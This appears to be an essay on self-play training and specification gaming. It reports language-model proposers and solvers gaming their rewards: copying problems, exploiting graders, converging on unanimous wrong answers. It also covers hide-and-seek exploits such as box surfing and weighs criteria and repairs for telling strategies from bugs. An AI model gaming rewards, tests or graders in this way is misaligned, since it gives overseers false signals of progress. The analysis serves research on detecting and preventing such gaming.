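The proposer's reward depends only on how often the solver succeeds, so the proposer can earn it with problems that teach nothing new. Zhao and colleagues tried to make problems harder by having the proposer build new programs around old ones, but it often wrote a program that just returned the old program's result. If the solver still failed the old problem half the time, the proposer would earn 0.5 for the copy. Other programs contained variables that revealed the answer. The researchers left these variables in because removing them made the model perform worse.

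Copying became much more common under the reward in *CompassPlay*, which was meant to measure a problem's training value directly. The reward is high if training on the new problem would change the solver's network in nearly the same direction as training on a reference problem. In the theorem-proving experiment, the reference was a theorem that the proposer could see, so an exact copy matched it perfectly. By the 75th round of training, 96 percent of the eligible problems were near-copies. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty cut this share to below 0.5 percent. With this correction, the solver proved 2,031 of 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under a plain difficulty reward. The difference is tiny and each method was run only once, but the corrected method reached 2,010 in 93 rounds, while the difficulty reward took 150.

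Unanswerable problems are the closest equivalent of sealed mazes. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the proposer's reward was the negative of the solver's average score, as for a minimax adversary. After 1,000 rounds, the proposer was asking for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. Some runs eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense".

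In some of these experiments, a separate network graded the answers, and the solver also learned to exploit it by responding to most requests in Python, whether or not that was helpful. The researchers added a score for the quality of each exchange to both roles' rewards and report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The addition made little difference in their benchmark test, which used a different grader. The model trained with the quality score beat the original in 40.6 percent of comparisons, and the model trained without it did so in 40.1 percent.

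### A third role to judge the problems

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that a problem can also be solvable and new but needlessly complicated. Their training runs were much longer than those in earlier work and used 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check proofs. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter solver tried every theorem eight times. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer, called the Conjecturer, wrote a related but simpler one.

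Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide. This is a copy of the starting model that scores each new problem from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the unproved theorem and the clarity of its wording. The proposer's reward is

reward = difficulty × Guide's score

The difficulty part is 0 if every attempt failed or the problem was among the easiest 30 percent in the batch, and 1 − s otherwise, where s is the fraction of attempts that succeeded. A convoluted problem that the solver proves once in eight attempts, with a Guide score of 0.2, receives a reward of 0.875 × 0.2 ≈ 0.18. A clear and relevant problem that the solver proves half the time, with a Guide score of 0.9, receives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

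When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, the proposer eventually wrote many more problems that the solver could prove and train on. But more than 80 percent of them had conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with under 10 percent of the original theorems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the original length. Proving any one part is enough to prove an "or" statement, so adding parts may be an easy way to make a problem confusing but still provable.

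The extra problems did not help the solver prove more of the original theorems. The version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. The researchers fitted curves to the share of theorems proved and estimated that it would level off at 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. These estimates vary by about 1.1 points, so the researchers treat smaller differences cautiously. The Guide's long-run benefit of 1.6 points is probably real but small.

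Showing the proposer an unproved theorem seems to have mattered more than the Guide. The method did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems when it had neither, but substantially better when it had the theorem alone. That version also beat one whose proposer never changed, because the solver soon mastered everything a fixed proposer wrote. The complicated problems therefore wasted some training, but self-play still helped.

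After about 200 rounds, the full method had proved more theorems than a 671-billion-parameter version of the model did with four attempts per theorem. This comparison favours the smaller model, which had tried each theorem about 1,600 times by then.

The Guide also depended on people to spot flaws in the problems first. Bailey and colleagues looked for these during a long test run, then rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise them. The Guide did not learn, and the researchers expect harder theorems to require a Guide that does.

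A proposer can also stop learning because of changes in the solver. With a different training algorithm, the solver's attempts at a problem became almost identical, so it usually proved a theorem on every attempt or on none. The proposer earns no reward in either case, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

### When the grader is wrong

Lean's compiler gives these systems a reliable grader, but many other systems rely on a model's answers or judgements. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that as the proposer in one such system, R-Zero, got stronger, the share of correct answers among those used for training fell from an estimated 79 to 63 percent. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school maths problems with a language model as the judge and little room for written reasoning. The judge's pass rate rose from 72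 to 94 percent, but only 20 percent of the answers were correct.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering the problems or grading the answers correctly matters more. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and predict their output. The filter, which they call a gate, admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, any readable response could enter the training data.

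They also varied the rewards. A grounded solver earned 1 for matching the program's real output. An intrinsic solver answered each problem 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that agreed with it, whether or not it was correct. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate, which was measured against the real output for a grounded proposer and against the proposer's claimed output for an intrinsic one.

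The researchers repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operations, in which every valid program has exactly one whole-number output. The table shows accuracy at predicting outputs.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Intrinsic | 67% | 63% |
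| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.7% | 18% |

The model learned with the gate on, even when its reward depended only on agreeing with itself, but Python training failed under every reward when the gate was off. Intrinsic solvers learned to give the same answer all 16 times, which earns the full reward whether or not the answer is right. Within about 200 steps, their answers were almost always unanimous and wrong. Grounded solvers failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on things like random ordering, so there was no stable answer to learn.

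Such programs cannot exist in the artificial language, where the grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy without the gate. Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering is sufficient for stable training and that no reward they tested is sufficient without it. The second claim holds for Python but not in general, because a correct reward was enough to prevent collapse in the artificial language. The gate also relies on running the programs, so even the intrinsic systems benefited from a reliable outside check.

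Pu and colleagues call one result the Grounded Proposer Paradox. With the gate off and an intrinsic solver, training collapsed faster when the proposer used real outputs than when it used its own claims. They suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver can more easily settle on a single answer. But elsewhere they say that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems, which seems to conflict with this explanation. In the artificial language, the solver also ended up more accurate with the grounded proposer (38 against 18 percent). The paradox concerns the speed of collapse in one setting, and it needs more runs.

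They also tested a leaky gate in the fully intrinsic system. Python accuracy barely changed, at 65 percent, when the gate admitted 20 percent of the faulty programs, but it fell to 0.4 percent when the gate admitted 40 percent. The average over several benchmarks was still slightly above its starting level with the 40 percent leak, so that average alone would not have shown the collapse. A 5 percent leak did almost no harm when it was present from the start (67 percent accuracy), but accuracy was only 48 percent in a run where the same leak began after 150 steps. Either the timing matters or results vary a lot between runs.

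A proposer can become less useful over time even with a strict gate. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of its problems entered the training data, and the solver stopped improving once it had used up the stored problems.

### How far the comparison with level builders holds

A proposer, like an adversary that builds levels, can earn rewards by making the learner fail. If the proposer gets no reward when the learner fails every attempt, it has no incentive to write impossible problems, much as a regret-based reward removes the incentive to build impossible mazes. But the proposer also gets no reward for a good problem that is still slightly too hard for the learner.

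*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies regret to language models more directly. Its proposer writes whole games as Python programs, each with a hint. The method estimates regret as the solver's average score with the hint minus the average without the hint, so it needs no separate antagonist. A 30-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 58.3 on eight benchmarks, compared with 53.0 for the best fixed set of games.

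A useless game could still earn the proposer a high reward. Suppose a prize is placed at random behind one of two doors, and the hint describes where it is. The solver wins half the time without the hint and every time with it, but practice cannot improve its guesses, as in the T-shaped mazes. More than half of the proposer's reward depends on keeping the solver's win rate without the hint near 40 to 60 percent, which the door game would also do. The proposer's instructions forbid hints that reveal the exact answer, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one of their published examples comes close.

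The comparison with mazes is weakest in grading. A sealed maze wastes training time, but the simulator never rewards the agent for reaching a goal it did not reach. A faulty grader can reward wrong answers, so training can make the solver worse. Lean theorems resemble mazes in this respect, because a compiler checks every proof. In *SPADE* the proposer also writes the code that scores the solver, so a mistake in that code can give a wrong answer a winning score.

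## Telling a creative strategy from a bug

An odd way of winning a game is harder to judge than an answer to a maths problem, which is right or wrong whatever score it receives. Baker and colleagues, who designed hide-and-seek, count box surfing among the six strategies that show how far competition can take agents, but near the end of their paper they also list it among the unwanted behaviours. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that surfing was exciting when it appeared.

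To tell a creative strategy from a bug, people tend to ask what the designers intended, what the rules allow, whether the behaviour would work outside the simulator, whether human players would accept it, or whether the game is still worth playing when agents use it. Each criterion has a serious weakness.

### Intentions and rules

Dharna and colleagues judge hide-and-seek strategies by what the designers intended. They write that the designers wanted agents to find creative strategies like those a person might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics, so surfing is a bug by that standard.

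If "unintended" just means "unforeseen", every original move counts as a bug, even though researchers often use self-play to get behaviour that nobody has thought of. OpenAI presents it as a finding that its agents used strategies it did not know the environment supported. A better criterion is whether the designers would have forbidden the strategy if they had thought of it beforehand. But that can only be guessed after the event, and the paper's two treatments of surfing suggest that Baker's team had no settled answer.

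Researchers can avoid the guesswork by writing down their intention first. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) does this with a simulated cleaning task that has a deliberate gap between the reward and the true aim, which lets researchers measure how much a repair helps. It notes that people have mostly catalogued specification gaming after a system had found a shortcut. However, designers can only plant a gap they know about, and the hide-and-seek exploits came from details nobody had considered.

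Judging by the rules can't distinguish a strategy from a bug, though it seems more objective, because the rules of a simulated game are its program and an agent can only do what the program allows. Quanta Magazine points out that nothing in the algorithms explicitly prohibited climbing on boxes. Nothing prohibited pushing a ramp through a wall either, so by this criterion no behaviour in a simulator could be a bug.

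The criterion works better for a game like Go, whose written rules exist apart from any program. If a Go program let someone place two stones in one turn, everyone would agree that the program had a bug. Hide-and-seek has no such rulebook, only a description in a research paper.

Even a full rulebook leaves some cases open. Philosophers of sport, whose academic field the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020) dates to the 1970s, use the term "formalism" for the view that the rules alone define a game. Deliberate fouls are a standard difficulty for this view. A basketball player who fouls an opponent to stop the clock accepts the stated penalty, and people disagree about whether this is cheating or good tactics. The penalty for leaving the hide-and-seek arena raises the same question, since it could be a punishment for breaking a rule or a known consequence of a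 permitted move. Under either reading, the learning algorithm treats the penalty only as a reduction in reward.

### Realism, acceptance and the quality of the game

Asking whether a behaviour would work outside the simulator is most useful when the simulator imitates something it can be compared with. Dharna and colleagues recount a case in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The agent found a way of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from ever firing, and it could even make a fireball disappear as it formed. Ha and Schmidhuber warned that policies like this fail in the actual game, so the agent had learned very little about Doom itself.

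Hide-and-seek has no original to compare it with. Judging it by realism would make some intended features, such as locking objects in place, as much of a bug as box surfing. The designers would first have to say which parts of the simulation they meant to be realistic, so the test would still depend on their intentions.

A behaviour can also work in reality and still be a cheat. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used simulated evolution to design a real electronic circuit that would produce a steady signal of 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell left out the capacitors that such a circuit normally needs. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. It would have stopped working if someone had switched off those computers.

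Human players can also suspect a mistake when a program makes a good move. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game was a shoulder hit, which presses on an opponent's stone from diagonally above. Go players learn to make this move on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project, recalls that players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones might have made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and players now regard such moves as reasonable.

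So players can be wrong at first, and the more original a move is, the more likely they are to reject it. Something similar happened in poker in 2017, when the program Libratus beat leading professionals partly by betting far more than the money already in the pot. Noam Brown, one of its creators, says strong players had long ignored such bets because they associated them with bad play. The bets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

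Players may also accept a strategy as fair without wanting to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues that the program Diplodocus played Germany mainly as a naval power, which experienced players avoid because it leaves the country exposed. He suspects that copying the program would improve his average results, but he dislikes the risk of throwing away a good game. Hide-and-seek has a more basic problem. Nobody plays OpenAI's version, so there are no player customs to judge its strategies by.

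The last criterion is whether the behaviour leaves a game worth playing. Fleeing clearly failed it in the early builds without a boundary, because hiders who fled always won and neither side had anything more to learn.

But it is hard to judge a game's prospects while the players are still learning. Someone who applied this criterion during the long period between ramp defence and box surfing would have concluded that ramp defence, which is generally considered a fair strategy, had ruined the game. Box surfing then revived the competition. A fair strategy can also end a game's development for good, as happens in tic-tac-toe once players learn to force a draw.

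### Applying the criteria

The table applies all five criteria to four behaviours from hide-and-seek and to Move 37. Several entries are matters of judgement.

| Behaviour | Intended? | Within the rules? | Works outside the simulator? | Acceptable to players? | Game still worth playing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfing on a box | No | Yes | No | Depends on the players | Yes |
| Locking ramps away | Yes | Yes | Yes, given some kind of lock | Yes | Yes, after a long stalemate |
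| Launching off a ramp | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| Fleeing the arena | No | Yes, later at a price | Yes | No | No |
| Move 37 | Unforeseen but welcome | Yes | Yes | Yes, after some disbelief | Yes |

Locking ramps away and Move 37 do well on every criterion. Fleeing does badly on the two criteria about the quality of play, even though a child could do it in a real park with a sheet of plywood. Ramp launching is hard to classify because nobody has published the cause of the upward motion. A skateboarder could do much the same if the slope redirected the seeker's speed, but the move would be impossible in the real world if the simulator was correcting an overlap between solid objects. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, mentions the launch while praising the agents for creatively pushing at the boundaries of their world, whereas OpenAI treats it as an unintended exploit.

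The criteria disagree most about surfing. It is physically absurd, and it also made for a better game.

### The hiders who trapped the seekers

Baker and colleagues' food protection game produced a behaviour that was physically sound but spoiled the game. The hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in, instead of building a fort around the food.

If someone had promised to stand still, two strong people could push them into a corner and box them in. Enclosing two seekers this way also takes only one or two boxes, while a fort around most of the food would take many more. But human players would surely object, because they agreed only to wait while the others hid, and a seeker trapped in a corner has nothing to do for the rest of the game.

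It seems fairest to call this a creative strategy in a game that lacked a rule. Children playing hide-and-seek leave the seeker alone during the count, usually without having to state that as a rule. The designers could have added the rule by fixing the seekers firmly in place during preparation.

The penalty for approaching the outer wall was meant to keep hiders near the food, but it accidentally discouraged the trap, which requires hiders to go into a corner. Compared with training without the penalty, the trap took twice as long to appear when the penalty started after the preparation phase, and four times as long when it applied throughout the game.

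A rough calculation suggests why the penalty delayed the trap without preventing it. Suppose a hider loses one point for every step it spends near the wall, and trying to build the trap keeps two hiders there for 30 steps each. If the penalty applies throughout the game, they lose 60 points. A perfect trap saves all 50 pieces of food, worth 150 points, so it is still well worth building. But a clumsy early attempt might delay the seekers only long enough to save 15 pieces, worth 45 points. The hiders would end up 15 points worse off, and training would discourage them from trying again. If the penalty starts only after preparation, the same attempt leaves them up to 45 points better off, as long as they back away from the wall in time. Chance differences between training runs may also explain part of the delay.

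### Judging by the purpose of the experiment

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that whether an exploit is a creative strategy or a bug depends on the purpose of the work. For a researcher testing whether a learning algorithm can achieve the objective it receives, finding a loophole is a good result because it demonstrates the algorithm's ingenuity. But a robot that turns a block upside down to collect the reward is no use to someone who wants it to stack blocks.

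This explains quite well why Baker and colleagues treat surfing in two ways. They wanted to show that competition keeps producing new strategies, and surfing is excellent evidence of that because it appeared after they thought the agents had finished finding them. But surfing is no use for their other hope, that such training would eventually produce skills useful in the physical world.

Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a scale, with the flipped block at the undesirable end and Move 37 at the desirable end. A solution's position depends on how correctly the designers specified the task. This test is somewhat circular for new cases, because designers usually find out that a specification was wrong when they see a result they dislike.

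The scale better explains why Move 37 is an easy case. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win at Go and rewarded it for winning, so any legal move that helped it win was what DeepMind wanted. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI's programmers did not care who won at hide-and-seek. They set up the contest to see what tools it would lead agents to use. A seeker could therefore earn a high reward in a way that was no use to the researchers, which can hardly happen in Go.

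Krakovna and colleagues also warn that a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one misses. Dharna and colleagues give an example from NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down, and it succeeded 40 percent of the time where earlier methods had often failed. But the agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mould, which made it hallucinate. Every monster then changed its appearance at each step, and the software recorded a success when one next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle.

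The weaker agents had seemed better behaved only because they had not discovered the trick. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues similarly found that language models gamed their tasks more after further reinforcement learning. An environment with no known exploits may still have some that a more capable agent would find.

### Classifying a case by its repair

Dharna and colleagues avoid some of these arguments by looking at what researchers changed afterwards. This worked tolerably for the StarCraft units that left the battlefield, but less well for hide-and-seek. The researchers stopped hiders from fleeing by adding walls, which changed the environment, and a penalty, which changed the reward. Dharna and colleagues put the case in their environment group because the fix involved both, and admit that it could easily have gone in the other group.

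Some repairs change neither the environment nor the agent's goal. In another of their cases, people watched short videos of a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

More seriously, this method sorts failures into kinds but cannot tell a failure from an invention. Baker and colleagues left surfing in the published game, so there is no repair to classify. Extending the method to count a behaviour as a bug only if the designers stopped it would make fleeing a bug and surfing a strategy, which matches how the team treated them. But designers also leave behaviours alone because repairs take time, and preventing surfing would have meant training the agents again for days.

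### Finding exploits

Watching recorded games is the only common method that doesn't require knowing what to look for. It revealed both the StarCraft and the NetHack exploits, after rising scores had made training appear to be going well. OpenAI's *Environment generation code for Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* includes a script for replaying saved hide-and-seek agents.

Watching games to find exploits takes people much longer when the behaviour is rare. If an exploit occurs in one game in 100, the chance of missing it in n games is 0.99ⁿ, so an observer has to watch about 300 games to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. At half a minute per game, that takes two and a half hours, and someone would have to repeat this at each later stage of training.

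Object statistics are much easier to collect over millions of games, but choosing which ones to collect takes work. They may also be falsely reassuring, because they miss any exploit that doesn't affect the chosen measurements.

Software can also look for values that should be impossible. When hiders removed ramps from the arena, for example, a single line of code could have reported any ramp outside the walls. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders got a ramp out by pushing it into a corner at just the right angle until it went through the wall. A similar check could catch some launches by flagging any agent that rises higher than its speed could carry it.

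Physics checks produce false alarms if their limits are too strict. MuJoCo's soft contacts let objects overlap slightly, so a rule against all overlap would go off constantly. Physics checks also miss behavior that stays within physical limits. A surfing seeker moves at an ordinary speed and stands at an ordinary height, and the hiders who trapped the seekers did nothing a physics check could detect.

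### Stopping them or leaving them in

Repairing the simulator deals with the cause, but accurate physics is slow. Calculating positions four times as often means a ramp can travel only a quarter as far into a wall between calculations, but the physics takes about four times as much computing. The designers must also retrain the agents, and they can no longer compare the new results directly with the old ones. Better physics would not have prevented surfing, because surfing relied on grabbing, which OpenAI's published code implements as a rule of the game, separately from its changes to MuJoCo.

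Penalties are easier to add than better physics, but they can distort other behaviour. Designers know one kind of extra reward that is safe in this respect. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* gives its form:

F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the situations before and after an action, γ is the discount factor, and φ is any function that assigns a number to each situation. Over an episode, the discounted terms cancel in pairs. If φ is zero at the end, only −φ of the starting situation remains, and the agent's actions can't change that. The extra reward can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

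For the same reason, it does not help against an exploit. If surfing is the seekers' best policy, it will still be the best after the designers add a term like this. A penalty that stops surfing has to change which policy is best, and it may then change more than the designers wanted. Extra points caused this kind of trouble in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent could score by hitting targets along the course and did not need to finish the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, often on fire, and scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

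Restricting what agents can do is more reliable than a penalty because no reward can make a forbidden action worthwhile. Letting agents push themselves only from the floor or a ramp would have ended surfing. But restrictions also rule out solutions nobody knows about. For example, simulated walking robots usually have to start again when their body drops below a certain height, which saves computation and makes learning more stable. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for unusual ways to move. They assumed that a robot could not travel with its feet off the ground, but the robot fell over and glided along on its hips, with its feet hardly ever touching the floor. It is debatable whether this counts as walking, but the usual rule would have prevented its discovery.

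Designers can also keep the behaviour, as Baker and colleagues did with surfing. This requires no immediate work and may lead to further discoveries, such as the hiders' habit of locking every box. However, agents then spend part of their training on skills that are useful only in an environment with that flaw, and an easy exploit can keep them from learning anything harder.

A bug seems to have held back an agent that OpenAI trained to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. The agent could click on an item in the recipe book, close the inventory at the right moment, and make the item appear without crafting it. It received the reward for a crafting table this way, but the table was unusable. OpenAI's researchers think this is the main reason the agent failed to learn even the steps needed to make a wooden pickaxe. Another version of the agent had first learned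 from recordings of people playing the opening minutes of the game. It already knew how to make a proper table and avoided the problem.
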